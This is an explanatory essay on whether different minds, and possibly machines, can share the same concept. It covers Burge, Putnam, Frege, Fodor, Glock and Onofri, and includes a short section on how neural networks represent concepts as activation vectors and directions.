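# Shared concepts: whether different minds can have the same concept, and whether machines can

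## What it means to share a concept

Concepts are the constituents of thoughts. The thought that dogs bark contains the concept DOG (philosophers write concepts in capitals), and so does the thought that dogs need exercise. Most people assume that two thinkers can have the same concept and often do. Philosophers call this principle publicity, and they disagree about what makes it true. The disagreement now extends to machines, because engineers train neural networks on human words and pictures and describe some of what the networks learn as concepts.

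Suppose a patient with sore wrists and his doctor are both thinking about arthritis. They share a word for the disease and some beliefs about it, such as that it hurts and stiffens the joints, though the doctor has many more beliefs about it and a few of the patient's may be wrong. If they also share the concept ARTHRITIS, that concept isn't the word, since a doctor who speaks only Mandarin can think about arthritis too. It also can't be everything each of them believes about the disease, because then hardly any two people would share a concept of anything.

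Philosophers call that body of beliefs, examples and associations a conception. Lalumera (2013), in *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, explains that many conceptions can go with one concept, and that a conception can be mistaken and get corrected. She starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who disagree about which principles are just have different conceptions of justice but the same concept of it. She also cites Georges Rey, who has long complained that psychologists study conceptions when they mean to study concepts. His complaint has some merit, though the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that psychologists simply mean something else by "concept". They mean a body of knowledge that people use to categorise and infer. O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak (2024), in *Concepts are Containers*, reply that a concept is a container for such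 knowledge. They say psychologists talk about the contents, much as someone who says "that DVD was boring" is talking about the film, while philosophers talk about the label.

In "dog eat dog", the word "dog" is one type (the repeatable word) with two tokens (its particular occurrences). The thought the patient had about his wrists this morning is also a token, an event in one head at one time. The doctor will never have that event, so whatever the two of them share must be something repeatable.

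The reference of a word or concept is the thing, kind or property that it is about. Its sense, in the terminology of the German logician Gottlob Frege, is the way it presents that thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but someone can know that Orwell was Orwell without knowing that Orwell was Blair, so Frege's followers give the two names different senses. If concepts differ whenever senses do, two people can think about the same man without having the same concept of him.

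Theories differ on what it takes to have a concept (concept possession). Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, separates this question from several others that people confuse with it, including what sort of thing a concept is and what makes it the concept of an apple rather than an orange. A theory can answer one of these questions and leave the others open.

A concept may also be shareable, meaning that more than one thinker could have it, without anyone sharing it. Suppose a mathematician defines a new kind of number and dies before telling anybody. Only one person ever had the concept, though nothing about it prevented others from having it.

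Having the same concept is different from having similar ones. Similarity comes in degrees and can fade along a chain. A's concept may resemble B's, and B's may resemble C's, while A's and C's have little in common. Sameness does neither, and logic seems to need it. If the patient thinks that arthritis has reached his thigh and the doctor thinks that it hasn't, they contradict each other only if both thoughts involve the same concept. If their concepts are merely similar, they could both be right. In *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, Schroeter and Schroeter therefore treat sameness of concepts as the basis of contradiction and entailment, and as the explanation for how people stay on the same topic with each other.

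### What kind of thing a concept is

There are three standard answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out along with the main objections to each.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, symbols in the mind or brain from which beliefs and desires are built. Someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy has inner symbols for Dave, Cathy and being taller, arranged in a certain way. On this view, two minds share a concept when they contain tokens of the same type of symbol, just as two speakers can each utter the word "chair". Since we can't compare people's neural symbols by their spelling, as we can with written words, the view needs another criterion for when two symbols belong to the same type.

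Another worry is that the symbols may not always be there. In Daniel Dennett's example, it may make good sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know it has no representation with that content.

Other philosophers think a concept is an ability. Having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett reached a view of this kind through a regress argument. If understanding a word means linking it to an inner item, we still have to ask what gives that item its significance. On the ability view, two people can share a concept in the same way that they can both know how to swim, and nothing inside them has to match. But no two people sort cats in exactly the same way, so its defenders have to explain which differences matter. Critics also argue that abilities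 do little to explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

The remaining answer is that concepts are abstract objects, usually Fregean senses. Two people share a concept when both grasp the same object, much as two people can both think of the number seven. This is the most literal kind of sharing, but "grasp" is a metaphor, and nobody has a settled account of how a mind in space and time can grasp something outside both. Jerry Fodor also asked why, if a thinker can think of one referent in different ways, they couldn't think of one sense in different ways. If they could, grasping the same sense would not guarantee thinking of it alike.

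One argument for treating concepts as abstract objects is that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, and it sounds odd to speak of mental representations that are in nobody's mind. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, defend the rival view that concepts are mental representations. The reply from that side is that a type of representation may have no tokens yet, or ever. The views can also be combined, for example by sorting mental representations into types according to the senses they express. So a philosopher can believe in shared concepts on any of the three views, but each gives a different account of what sharing a concept consists in.

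### Burge's arthritis case

The best-known answer to the question of how much a person must get right to have the ordinary concept comes from a three-step thought experiment in the philosopher Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979).

In the first step, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that he has had it for years, that it is more painful in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

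In the second step, Burge changes only the man's community. He asks the reader to imagine the same man, with the same body, diseases and pains, hearing and saying the same words at the same times, up to the moment he first reports his fear. But in this community, doctors, dictionary-makers and well-informed laypeople also apply the word "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh.

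In the third step, Burge interprets the situation described in the second. In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis. The man has no other word for arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept, so he has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true thought, different from the false one the actual patient expresses with the same words. The two men are physically identical, yet the contents of their thoughts differ. Burge attributes this difference to their social surroundings.

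The resulting position is social externalism, which Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, defines as the thesis that many of a person's mental states depend on the social environment for being the states they are. The first step already contains what matters for sharing a concept. People ordinarily say that the patient had a false belief about *arthritis*, and he accepts the correction in those terms rather than answering that he had been thinking of some other ailment. He and his doctor share a concept even though his conception contains an error that any dictionary would correct.

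This is not a proof, and Sawyer notes that Burge never offered it as one. An opponent can insist that the patient had his own concept, which covered thighs as well as joints, and that what he believed was true. But nearly everybody misapplies some words in marginal cases, so this opponent would have to reinterpret much of what people say and believe.

Åsa Wikforss found a cleverer way to resist Burge's conclusion. She argues that medicine might one day discover that arthritis occurs outside the joints, so the patient's mistake, if it is one, is an ordinary factual mistake. The two communities may simply hold different theories about the same disease. Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that the word applies correctly only to joints. People in the story may be unable to tell whether the patient or their own theory is wrong, but that is only a limit on what they know.

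She also points to a later case of Burge's. A man knows how everyone uses "sofa" but comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under any weight, and that the talk about sitting on them is a delusion. He proposes reasonable tests. Lalumera observes that saying he uses the word differently would not settle the argument, because he wants to persuade other people that they are wrong about the same things. This seems a better case for shared concepts than the one with a half-understood word, since the man knows the language and still disagrees about nearly everything that matters.

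### The division of linguistic labour

A few years before Burge, Hilary Putnam made a related point about words in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, as anyone else's would. Nothing in his head could account for this difference in reference, so it must depend on something outside his head.

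Putnam's explanation was a division of labour. Many people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a metal is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but only the testers need to know how to identify the metal, because the rest can rely on them. Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has some words like "gold", whose criteria only some speakers know. "Chair" is not such a word. He compared these words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

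Putnam wrote that his "concept" of an elm was exactly the same as his "concept" of a beech, but he was describing what this report calls conceptions. Burge's patient and doctor share a concept, though they have different conceptions of it. If Burge's reasoning extends to Putnam, he has separate concepts of elms and beeches even though his conceptions of them are nearly identical. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", which the reviewer of Burge's essays *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks is misleading. On Burge's view, the thoughts are in the head, but the world outside partly determines which thoughts they are.

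Philosophers commonly explain both examples by deference: a speaker relies on other people's usage to fix what his own word or concept is about. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, point out that the word "deference" occurs in neither Putnam's paper nor Burge's, and they argue that the idea has no place in the theory. They distinguish epistemic deference, the uncontroversial practice of believing what experts say about arthritis, from semantic deference, which is wanting one's word to refer to whatever the experts refer to. They argue that sharing a meaning does not require semantic deference. Someone may trust gurus over doctors, or refuse on principle to defer to anyone, and still mean arthritis by "arthritis". Some words, such as "tall", have no experts. On their account, speakers share a meaning through causal and historical connections between their uses of the word.

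Cappelen and Deutsch's cases count against any theory that requires speakers to have a particular intention. They less clearly rule out a weaker requirement, such as that speakers be ready to accept correction. Cappelen and Deutsch reply by imagining an anarchist who avoids whatever deferential behaviour a theorist names. But if a speaker never let anyone correct him on any word, it would at some point become hard to believe that his words had their ordinary meanings. Which version of externalism one accepts will matter for language models, which get their words from human usage but may not defer to it.

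### Vectors, activations and "concepts" in machine learning

Researchers who study neural networks use the same vocabulary in a more technical sense. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, for example one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights, over very many examples, until the network does its task well, such as labelling pictures or predicting the next piece of a text. Generally, nobody decides in advance what a given unit should respond to.

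When the network processes an input, the activations in one layer form a list of numbers, a vector. This vector is the network's representation of that input at that layer. It often has thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose a picture of a dog produces (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), a cat (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) and a truck (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). Each list marks a point in space, and the distance between two points u and v is

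d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + (u₃ − v₃)²).

The vector for dog is about 0.17 from the vector for cat and about 1.28 from the vector for truck. Researchers often use the cosine of the angle between vectors instead, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.99 for dog and cat and 0.30 for dog and truck. By both measures, the network represents dogs as more like cats than like trucks.

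A *direction* in this space can also carry information. A researcher might average the vectors for many pictures with dogs, average those for many pictures without, and subtract the second average from the first. If new pictures with dogs reliably land further along the resulting direction than pictures without, the researcher may say that the network has a "concept" of dogs. In machine learning, the word often means only a feature of the input that the activations track, or the direction that tracks it. This sense is much weaker than the one in which a concept is a constituent of thoughts, because a researcher can use such a direction to tell from the activations whether a dog is present without knowing whether the network has any thoughts that DOG could be part of.

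Two networks are easier to compare by the distances between items in each network than by their lists of numbers. Comparing the lists entry by entry can't show whether the networks share such a concept, because training usually starts from random weights, so the fortieth number in one network has no particular connection with the fortieth in the other. Both networks may put dogs near cats and far from trucks without having a single number in common, and their arrangements can match closely, roughly or hardly at all.

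## Frege's argument that concepts are not items in one mind

As with two separately trained networks, no item inside one person is also inside another. Gottlob Frege thought this ruled out theories that treat concepts as items in individual minds.

Philosophers who take concepts to be mental representations (representationalists, for short) have often said that concepts are mental particulars. A mental particular is an individual item in someone's mind or brain, such as a symbol or an image, which exists at a certain time and has causes and effects. Frege's argument against this view has two premises and a conclusion:

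1. Different people can have the same concept.
2. A mental particular belongs to one person only.
3. So concepts are not mental particulars.

"The same" means one and the same thing here, so a close likeness would not be enough.

Glock (2009), in *Concepts: Where Subjectivism Goes Wrong*, defends the argument and traces it to Frege's contrast between ideas and senses. Frege used "idea" (*Vorstellung*) for mental particulars, including sensations, mental images and other inner representations. He thought a person's ideas were as private as their pleasures and pains. If Anne and Sarah each picture the Eiffel Tower, there are two mental pictures, however alike. A sense, by contrast, "may be the common property of many people". Frege concluded that senses are objective, though not physical.

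He also suspected that nobody could compare two people's ideas exactly, because nobody has both in one consciousness. Glock considers this claim highly problematic, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because two people's ideas would still be two ideas even if they matched in every detail.

Frege used the word "concept" for the referent of a predicate such as "is a dog". Margolis and Laurence explain that this referent is a function from objects to truth values, which gives *true* for every dog and *false* for everything else. So two predicates that are true of exactly the same things stand for the same Fregean concept. If all animals with hearts have kidneys, and vice versa, then "has a heart" and "has kidneys" stand for one Fregean concept, although thinking that a frog has a heart is different from thinking that it has kidneys. Frege's senses are closer to what most philosophers now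 call concepts. His clearest statement of the argument is about senses, and Glock applies it to concepts in the modern meaning of the word.

### Why think that people share concepts?

In ordinary talk, people take it for granted that different minds share concepts, and so do historians of ideas. Historians ask whether the Greek concept of *eudaimonia* is our concept of happiness, which would be pointless if no two people ever had the same concept. But ordinary talk may be loose. Philosophers also appeal to communication, disagreement, psychological explanation and memory, and these don't all support equally strong claims.

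Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, distinguishes three senses in which two people can share a concept. In the strongest sense, their concepts have the same referent and the same cognitive content, which is whatever can make two concepts of one thing differ. In a weaker sense, the referent is the same and the cognitive content is similar. In the weakest sense, only the referent has to be the same.

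Words express concepts, so if Anne's concept of water differs from Sarah's, they mean different things by the word "water". The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued on this basis that people must share concepts in the strongest sense to communicate. Lalumera replies that sharing a referent is enough. Two people talking about the Eiffel Tower may associate different images and facts with it, but the listener can follow as long as she can pick out the same tower.

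Sameness of reference seems nearly enough for communication. But someone who knows George Orwell only by that name will be lost when a friend mentions Eric Blair, because she doesn't connect the name with her concept of the man. Margolis and Laurence add the condition that speakers and hearers reliably interpret each other's sentences in the same way, whether or not they know that they do. Successful communication is therefore evidence that people's concepts have the same reference and that they coordinate reliably, but it leaves open whether their concepts must match in any finer way.

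When the patient thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh and the doctor thinks that he hasn't, one of them must be wrong. This kind of disagreement requires only that their concepts have the same reference. If Anne thinks that Orwell was tall and Sarah thinks that Blair was not, they can't both be right, though they may have different concepts of the man. A stricter kind of disagreement, in which one person denies the very thought that the other affirms, does require the same concept. People usually recognise a disagreement without first checking that the names they use refer to the same man, which is some reason to think that many disagreements are of the stricter kind.

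Fodor's best-known argument starts from the way people explain each other's behaviour, using generalisations such as "thirsty people seek water". If everyone else's concept of water were different from his, Fodor wrote, then "only I have ever wanted a drink of water", and the generalisation would apply to him alone. Sameness of reference isn't enough, because someone who longs to meet Orwell may walk past a door marked "Blair". But the generalisations may not need exactly the same concepts either. Lalumera cites Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz's reply that people go to chiropractors when their backs hurt, and that explaining this doesn't require their concepts to be identical. Fodor's argument therefore supports similarity of content at most, unless he was right that similar concepts must have identical parts.

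Memory gives the least support to the claim that concepts are not items in one mind. What someone learned about birds on Monday helps on Friday only if the thoughts on both days are about birds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such a person as using different tokens of one type of representation. So a concept must outlast any momentary thought. But a lasting symbol stored in one brain would explain this as well as a shared concept would, and that symbol would be a mental particular that nobody else had.

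A philosopher could accept all of this and still deny that different people can have literally the same concept. Fodor could not, because one of the five conditions he called non-negotiable in his 1998 book on concepts was that concepts are public, meaning that many people can and do have the same ones. Glock prefers the word "shareable", because a person's nose is public, in that others can observe it, but is not shared. Another of Fodor's five conditions was that concepts are mental particulars. He therefore accepted Frege's first premise and rejected his conclusion.

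### Two tokens of one type

Fodor thought he could do this because Frege had overlooked the difference between types and tokens. On Fodor's theory, the symbols in people's brains form a "language of thought" and combine into sentences. When Anne and Sarah both believe that dogs bark, Anne's brain contains one token of the mental sentence DOGS BARK and Sarah's contains another. Both tokens are of the same type, so they have the same belief, and because each sentence contains a token of DOG, they also share the concept DOG.

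Margolis and Laurence give the same reply, and they find Frege's case "especially disappointing". If Anne and Sarah each say "snow is white", it would be silly to conclude that they can't utter the same sentence, and Margolis and Laurence see no reason why thoughts should be different. In Fodor's comparison, many animals have in common that they are vertebrates, but it doesn't follow that their spines aren't things.

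This reply is powerful because it explains how people share concepts without a separate realm of senses for them to grasp. The types it relies on are no more mysterious than the word "snow", and the tokens in each head can cause other thoughts and actions. But the representationalist still needs a criterion for sorting the tokens into types.

### What Anne and Sarah have in common

Glock agrees that the reply explains how people could share concepts, but he asks what it implies they share. It can't be a token, because Anne's token is in Anne's brain and Sarah's is in Sarah's, so it must be the type. But types are abstract, as Fodor said, and so are not in anybody's head. What Anne and Sarah share is therefore not a mental particular, which is what Frege concluded.

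The comparison with speech helps Frege. If "sentence" replaces "concept" in his argument and "utterance" replaces "mental particular", the argument becomes that different people can utter the same sentence, but an utterance belongs to only one speaker, so sentences are not utterances. That conclusion is true, and reaching it does not require confusing types with tokens.

To hold on to both of his conditions, Fodor would have to reason in this way:

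- Concepts, in the sense of types, are shareable.
- Concepts, in the sense of tokens, are particulars.
- So concepts are shareable particulars.

Glock objects that this argument equivocates, because "concept" means one thing in the first line and another in the second. An argument with the same flaw would be that banks slope down to rivers, banks lend money, and therefore some sloping ground by a river lends money.

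Fodor tried to remove the tension with the word "qua". He wrote that modes of presentation (the ways of thinking that distinguish two concepts of one thing) are tokens qua things in the head and types qua abstract objects. Glock observes that "qua" has two uses. It can distinguish two roles of one thing, as when a woman welcomes wind farms qua environmentalist but dislikes them qua rambler. It can also distinguish two things that share a name, such as belief qua state of mind and belief qua what someone believes. If Fodor meant one thing with two roles, that thing would have to be both located in a head and abstract, which is impossible. If he meant two things with one name, he was equivocating.

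Fodor seems unable to avoid this problem, because he insisted on both conditions. It is less clear that Margolis and Laurence face it. They define concepts as mental representations, a phrase that can cover types, and they count the philosopher Wayne Davis as an ally although he holds that concepts are types. But if they mean types, they do not disagree with Frege's conclusion, and their charge that he confused types with tokens fails.

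### The bicycle and other ways out

Glock argues that a concept can't be a token in the brain, because two people can share a concept without sharing any token. Anne and Sarah, for example, have separate brains but share the concept DOG. One might object that people can share mental particulars, just as two demonstrators holding up one placard share a token of its slogan. Glock replies that tokens in the brain are not shared in this way, though one can imagine conjoined twins who share neural activity.

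A representationalist might instead redefine "shareable" so that a token counts as shareable if it belongs to a type that can have many tokens. Anne's token of DOG would then be both a particular and shareable. Glock compares this to saying that Anne and Sarah, who are far apart, are riding the same bicycle at the same moment. That is fine to say if it means that they have the same model. But someone who insists that they are riding the same *individual* bicycle, and then explains that this only means their two bicycles are of one model, has withdrawn the claim. There are still two bicycles, so if Anne gets a puncture, Sarah can ride on. What they share is the model, which is not an individual bicycle.

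The new definition also has the odd result that the type DOG isn't shareable, even though it is the one thing both women have. This is because the type is not itself a token of a type with many tokens.

A more ambitious proposal relies on the metaphysician David Armstrong's suggestion that a universal, such as redness, is wholly present in each thing that has it. If types are like this, the whole type DOG could be in both Anne's head and Sarah's, and have effects in each. Glock raises two difficulties. If redness is in the same place as one tomato and also in the same place as another, then the two tomatoes seem to be in the same place, since having the same location is transitive. And if redness were wholly present in a tomato, someone could destroy redness by painting that tomato green.

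Neither difficulty seems decisive. Armstrong's defenders can say that transitivity holds only for things with one location each, and that painting one tomato removes redness only from that tomato. Glock says he hasn't refuted Armstrong, who wavered over whether universals are in space at all. Glock's better point is that the proposal doesn't help Fodor, because a universal present in many heads is still not a particular. The proposal might suit a representationalist who cares only that concepts have locations and effects.

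The remaining option is to give up the first premise. Anne would have her concept of dogs and Sarah would have hers, and the two concepts would merely resemble each other. Some metaphysicians treat properties this way, replacing the one redness of many tomatoes with many particular rednesses, which they call tropes. Their critics ask whether things can resemble each other without having something in common. Glock doesn't try to settle that dispute. He points out that Fodor couldn't take this option because he rejected mere similarity. Clark and Prinz can take it, and the reasons for believing in shared concepts are not strong enough to rule it out for everyone.

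### Signs and what they signify

Glock thinks that even if Fodor had conceded the point and said that concepts are *types* of mental symbol, he would still have been wrong, because a concept is what a symbol expresses and not a symbol of any kind.

One of Glock's arguments starts from Fodor's own reason for believing in shared concepts, which was that different people can believe the same thing. What they believe is the content of the belief, for example that dogs bark. A sentence in the brain may express this content, but it isn't what they believe. If sharing a belief explains sharing a concept, concepts should be parts of the content. Fodor also said that word meanings are concepts, and that some mental representations *express* concepts. Glock objects that this makes concepts both mental words and the meanings of those words.

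Georges Rey also argues that people can share a concept without sharing a type of symbol. One person may think of cities with the word "city", another with "ville", and a third with an image of bustling boulevards. All three can have the same concept, and one can believe that cities are healthy places to live while another doubts it.

A defender of Fodor can answer that all three also have the same symbol in the language of thought, whatever words or images accompany it. But that is a guess about brains, and Glock sees no reason why people who share a belief must process anything in the same way. He considers the popular idea that neural networks represent cities pictorially while digital computers represent them symbolically. These representations would work very differently, but he thinks they could still express the same concept.

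Margolis and Laurence have a better answer, which is that the same tokens can be sorted into types in more than one way. "Cat" and the French "chat" belong to different types when sorted by spelling but to the same type when sorted by meaning. A concept could then be a broad type that includes every representation with a certain meaning, just as the kind *cat* includes both Persians and Siamese. Glock replies that no *symbol* has both "city" and "ville" as its tokens, and that the two words share only their meaning.

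Both sides now agree that whether two people have the same concept depends on meaning, but they disagree about whether the concept is the meaning or the type of representation that has it. Frege's argument doesn't favor either view, since people can share meanings and types equally well. Glock's further arguments show that people can share a concept without sharing a form of symbol. They seem less successful against the view that a concept is a type that groups representations by meaning alone.

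The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing the dispute as merely one about the word "concept", because one can make any dispute look verbal by giving each side its own word. Philosophers who disagree about moral goodness could speak of "good1" and "good2" and still disagree about how to live. Sutton (2004), in *Are concepts mental representations or abstracta?*, also denies that the dispute is verbal. He says the main difference is whether concepts have tokens. The word "dog" has tokens, but the number seven does not, and neither do concepts if they are abstract senses. Sutton argues that concepts do have tokens, because they have lexical properties, like those of words, as well as meanings.

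### What a representationalist can keep

Sutton's position lets a representationalist accept Frege's argument while giving up little. According to Glock, Sutton concedes that thinkers stand in relations to abstract types, but adds that they can do so only by having concrete tokens. The representationalist must give up the claim that the concepts people share are items in their heads, but can still say that thinking consists of events involving such items.

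Most of the theory's explanations depend only on the tokens and don't require Anne and Sarah to share one. For example, Sue reaches for a glass because she wants wine and believes the glass contains some. On this theory, her desire and belief are physical states of her brain that together move her arm. The theory also explains how people can have so many different thoughts. Margolis and Laurence borrow a calculation from the psychologist George Miller. If a speaker has ten words to choose from at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences of twenty words, about a billion for every neuron in the brain. A brain can't store a separate item for each corresponding thought, but it can build the thoughts from a limited stock of symbols.

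Davis (2005), in *Nondescriptive Meaning and Reference*, goes further than Sutton and builds the concession into his definition. He treats thoughts as types of event and concepts as their parts. Each thinker has only tokens of these types. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of one of his earlier books objects that this leaves it unclear how anyone could know that they share a concept with someone else. Davis answers that people can tell from each other's behaviour, and the reviewer wonders whether, in that case, the concepts explain anything.

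The objection is weaker than it looks, because concepts may explain behaviour even if behaviour is the only evidence for them, just as a disease explains the symptoms by which a doctor detects it. If Margolis and Laurence are right about communication, Anne and Sarah can talk about dogs as long as the word "dog" is reliably associated with the same type of token in both of them, even if neither can prove it.

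## What makes two thinkers' concepts the same

Representationalists still have to say what makes Anne's and Sarah's tokens of DOG belong to the same type, and philosophers who take concepts to be abstract senses have to say when two people grasp the same sense. Both need a criterion of sameness, a rule of the form "A's concept is the same as B's if and only if...". It is hard to find one that gives sensible answers both for people who understand each other and for people who are confused.

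### Two principles in tension

In *The Publicity of Thought*, Onofri (2017) sets out two principles that such a rule should satisfy. He applies them to whole thoughts, but they carry over to concepts, because two thoughts that differ in only one place must contain different concepts there.

- Publicity: if two people communicate successfully, they can have the same thought. And if a person has a thought at one time and her memory works, she can have the same thought later.
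- The Fregean constraint: suppose a person can rationally believe that an object is F, thinking of it under thought *t*₁, and at the same time believe that it is not F, thinking of it under thought *t*₂. Then *t*₁ and *t*₂ are different thoughts.

An astronomer might call a body in the evening sky Hesperus and a body in the morning sky Phosphorus without knowing that both are the planet Venus. She might then believe that Hesperus is bright and deny that Phosphorus is. She would be wrong about the sky without reasoning badly, so by the Fregean constraint she has two thoughts, and HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS are different concepts.

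A criterion of sameness sorts everyone's thoughts into groups, and thoughts in the same group count as the same thought. Sorting them by what they refer to would easily satisfy publicity, but it would put the astronomer's two thoughts together. Giving every thought its own group would separate hers, but then no two people could share a thought. Bourdoncle explains in *Shareability of Thought and Frege's Constraint* (2022) that the Fregean constraint requires a finer sorting than reference provides, while shared thoughts require groups with more than one member. Many sortings fall between these extremes, so the two principles don't obviously contradict each other, but the best-known criteria fail to satisfy both.

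Holism is the view that a thought's identity depends on all its inferential links, which are the thinker's dispositions to infer other thoughts from it or to infer it from them. The astronomer would infer from the thought that Hesperus is bright that the brightest body in the evening sky is bright. She wouldn't infer this from the thought that Phosphorus is bright, so holists correctly count these as two thoughts. But her thought about Hesperus is also linked to her thoughts about the rest of the Solar System. If a colleague disagrees with her about any of this, he doesn't have her thought that Hesperus is bright, even if he says the same words and looks at the same planet. Two people hardly ever agree about everything connected with a subject, so they hardly ever share a thought, and holists accept this. The astronomer wouldn't keep her own thoughts for long either, because each new thing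 she learned about planets would change the links.

A holist might try to count only the important links, but Duhau Girola (2012), in *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, sees no principled way to decide which ones they are. She also shows that a criterion can be both too coarse and too fine. Suppose two concepts are the same if the thinkers associate the same description with them. Bob thinks there were two men called Albert Einstein, and all he believes about each is that the man was a famous twentieth-century German physicist. Bob needs two concepts, since he can rationally believe something about one Einstein and deny it about the other, but the criterion gives him only one because he associates the same description with both. It also implies that most other people don't share a concept of Einstein, since they associate different descriptions with him.

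### Crimmins's argument against publicity

The philosopher Mark Crimmins argued that no criterion could do better. His argument borrows two characters from John Perry: the philosopher David Hume and Heimson, a madman who thinks he is Hume. Onofri leaves out Heimson's delusion when he reconstructs the argument, because the argument doesn't depend on it.

Both men say "Hume wrote the *Treatise*". Hume considers the book a masterpiece. Heimson has heard of it in two different ways and thinks there are two books called the *Treatise*, one a masterpiece and the other an unpopular work of scepticism. He believes that Hume wrote both. Let *b*\* be Hume's belief, *b*₁ Heimson's belief about the supposedly unpopular book, and *b*₂ Heimson's belief about the supposed masterpiece. The argument is:

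1. If *b*₁ = *b*\*, then there is a basis for identifying *b*₁ with *b*\*.
2. If there is a basis for identifying *b*₁ with *b*\*, then by the same basis *b*₁ = *b*₂.
3. But *b*₁ ≠ *b*₂.
4. So *b*₁ ≠ *b*\*.
5. If publicity is true, then *b*₁ = *b*\*.
6. So publicity is false.

Premise 3 follows from the Fregean constraint, since Heimson could rationally give up one of his beliefs and keep the other. The reason for premise 2 is that Heimson's two beliefs seem equally good candidates for being the same belief as Hume's. Both are about the same book and author as Hume's belief, and Heimson expresses both in Hume's words. If these similarities make either belief the same as Hume's, they also make Heimson's two beliefs the same as each other.

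Premise 5 is true only if the two men communicate, so Onofri describes a conversation between them. Hume holds a copy of the book and says that Hume wrote the *Treatise*. Heimson thinks the copy is the unpopular work and agrees. He is wrong about the book's reputation, but he knows which book Hume is talking about. That seems to be enough for communication. If it is, publicity requires that *b*₁ and *b*\* be the same belief.

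### Duhau's case for giving publicity up

Duhau Girola also concludes that concepts are not public, but she does so by examining theories of concepts. Those who take concepts to be mental representations could sort them by content. If content is reference, the sorting is too coarse, and if it is the representation's whole role in the thinker's mind, the sorting is as fine as the holist's. They could sort representations by their physical properties instead, but no two brains are physically alike. Sutton proposed sorting them by lexical properties, which depend on a thinker's basic disposition to treat two tokens as the same. This separates the astronomer's two concepts, but nobody has such a disposition towards a token in someone else's head, so the proposal can't show that two people share a concept.

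She thinks that abstract senses don't help. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. To explain this, a theory has to mention some difference in how he thought of her, and that difference must be in his head. But then the difference is his own, and the theory still has to explain how to compare what is in different people's heads.

So one principle must be given up, and Duhau Girola thinks it can't be the Fregean constraint. If Oedipus had only one concept of Jocasta, the only explanation for his behaviour would be that he was irrational, and he wasn't. She is more willing to give up publicity, because she thinks people can understand each other with concepts that are merely similar.

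She argues well against the criteria she surveys, but she doesn't rule out every theory that could satisfy both principles. Most of these criteria compare the features of one person's token with those of another's. Sutton's criterion depends on how a thinker relates two tokens, but only within one mind. Her survey therefore leaves out the connections between tokens in different minds.

### Sameness as a connection

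Relationists think those connections determine whether two thinkers share a concept. Valente and Verdejo (2021), in *Relationism and the Problem of Publicity*, define relationism as the view that two concepts are the same if and only if their tokens stand in a certain external relation. Valente's thesis *Thinking Alike* (2020), which includes a version of the paper, illustrates this with height and location. Whether Anne is taller than Sarah depends only on how tall each of them is, but whether she is south of Sarah depends on where they are, which nobody could find out by examining the two women alone. Relationists think sharing a concept is more like being south of someone than like being taller.

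Onofri had argued that publicity and the Fregean constraint were inconsistent, but a year later he changed his mind and proposed a relation he calls linking. Two thoughts are linked if their thinkers know that the thoughts ascribe the same property to the same object. In the first version of his criterion, two thoughts are the same if and only if they are linked.

This answers Crimmins. Hume and Heimson both know that they are talking about the book in Hume's hand, so *b*₁ and *b*\* are linked. Heimson doesn't know that his own two beliefs are about one book, so *b*₁ and *b*₂ are not linked. *b*₂ and *b*\* are not linked either, because Heimson thinks the masterpiece is a different book from the one Hume is holding. Linking therefore provides a basis for identifying *b*₁ with *b*\* without identifying *b*₁ with *b*₂, so premise 2 is false. The result may seem odd, because Hume thinks his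 book is a masterpiece and so *b*\* has more in common with *b*₂. Onofri accepts this. He claims only that a criterion based on linking satisfies both principles and one based on matching beliefs doesn't, not that the result is intuitive.

Onofri treats two other arguments in the same way. In one, from Richard Heck, Al and Rose look at a bottle from different sides and agree that it is half-empty. If Al moved to Rose's side, he might fail to recognise the bottle and think "that one isn't half-empty", so by the Fregean constraint his thoughts from the two sides are different. Heck seems to assume that Al's thought from Rose's side would be the same as Rose's, which would mean that the thought he had when he agreed with her was different from hers. Onofri replies that seeing a bottle from the same side isn't what makes two thoughts the same. Al and Rose attend to the bottle together and know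 that they do, and this links the thoughts they have in conversation.

The other argument, from Brian Loar, is a variation on Burge's arthritis case. Paul understands the English word "arthritis" well. While living in France he learns "arthrite", which he thinks names a different disease, one that can occur in the thigh. He tells a bilingual doctor in French that he has "arthrite" in his ankles, and the doctor agrees. Paul's English thought is closer to the doctor's in its connections with other beliefs, but he has communicated his French thought. He relies on the doctor to settle what counts as "arthrite", so each of them knows that they mean the same disease, and they share the French thought.

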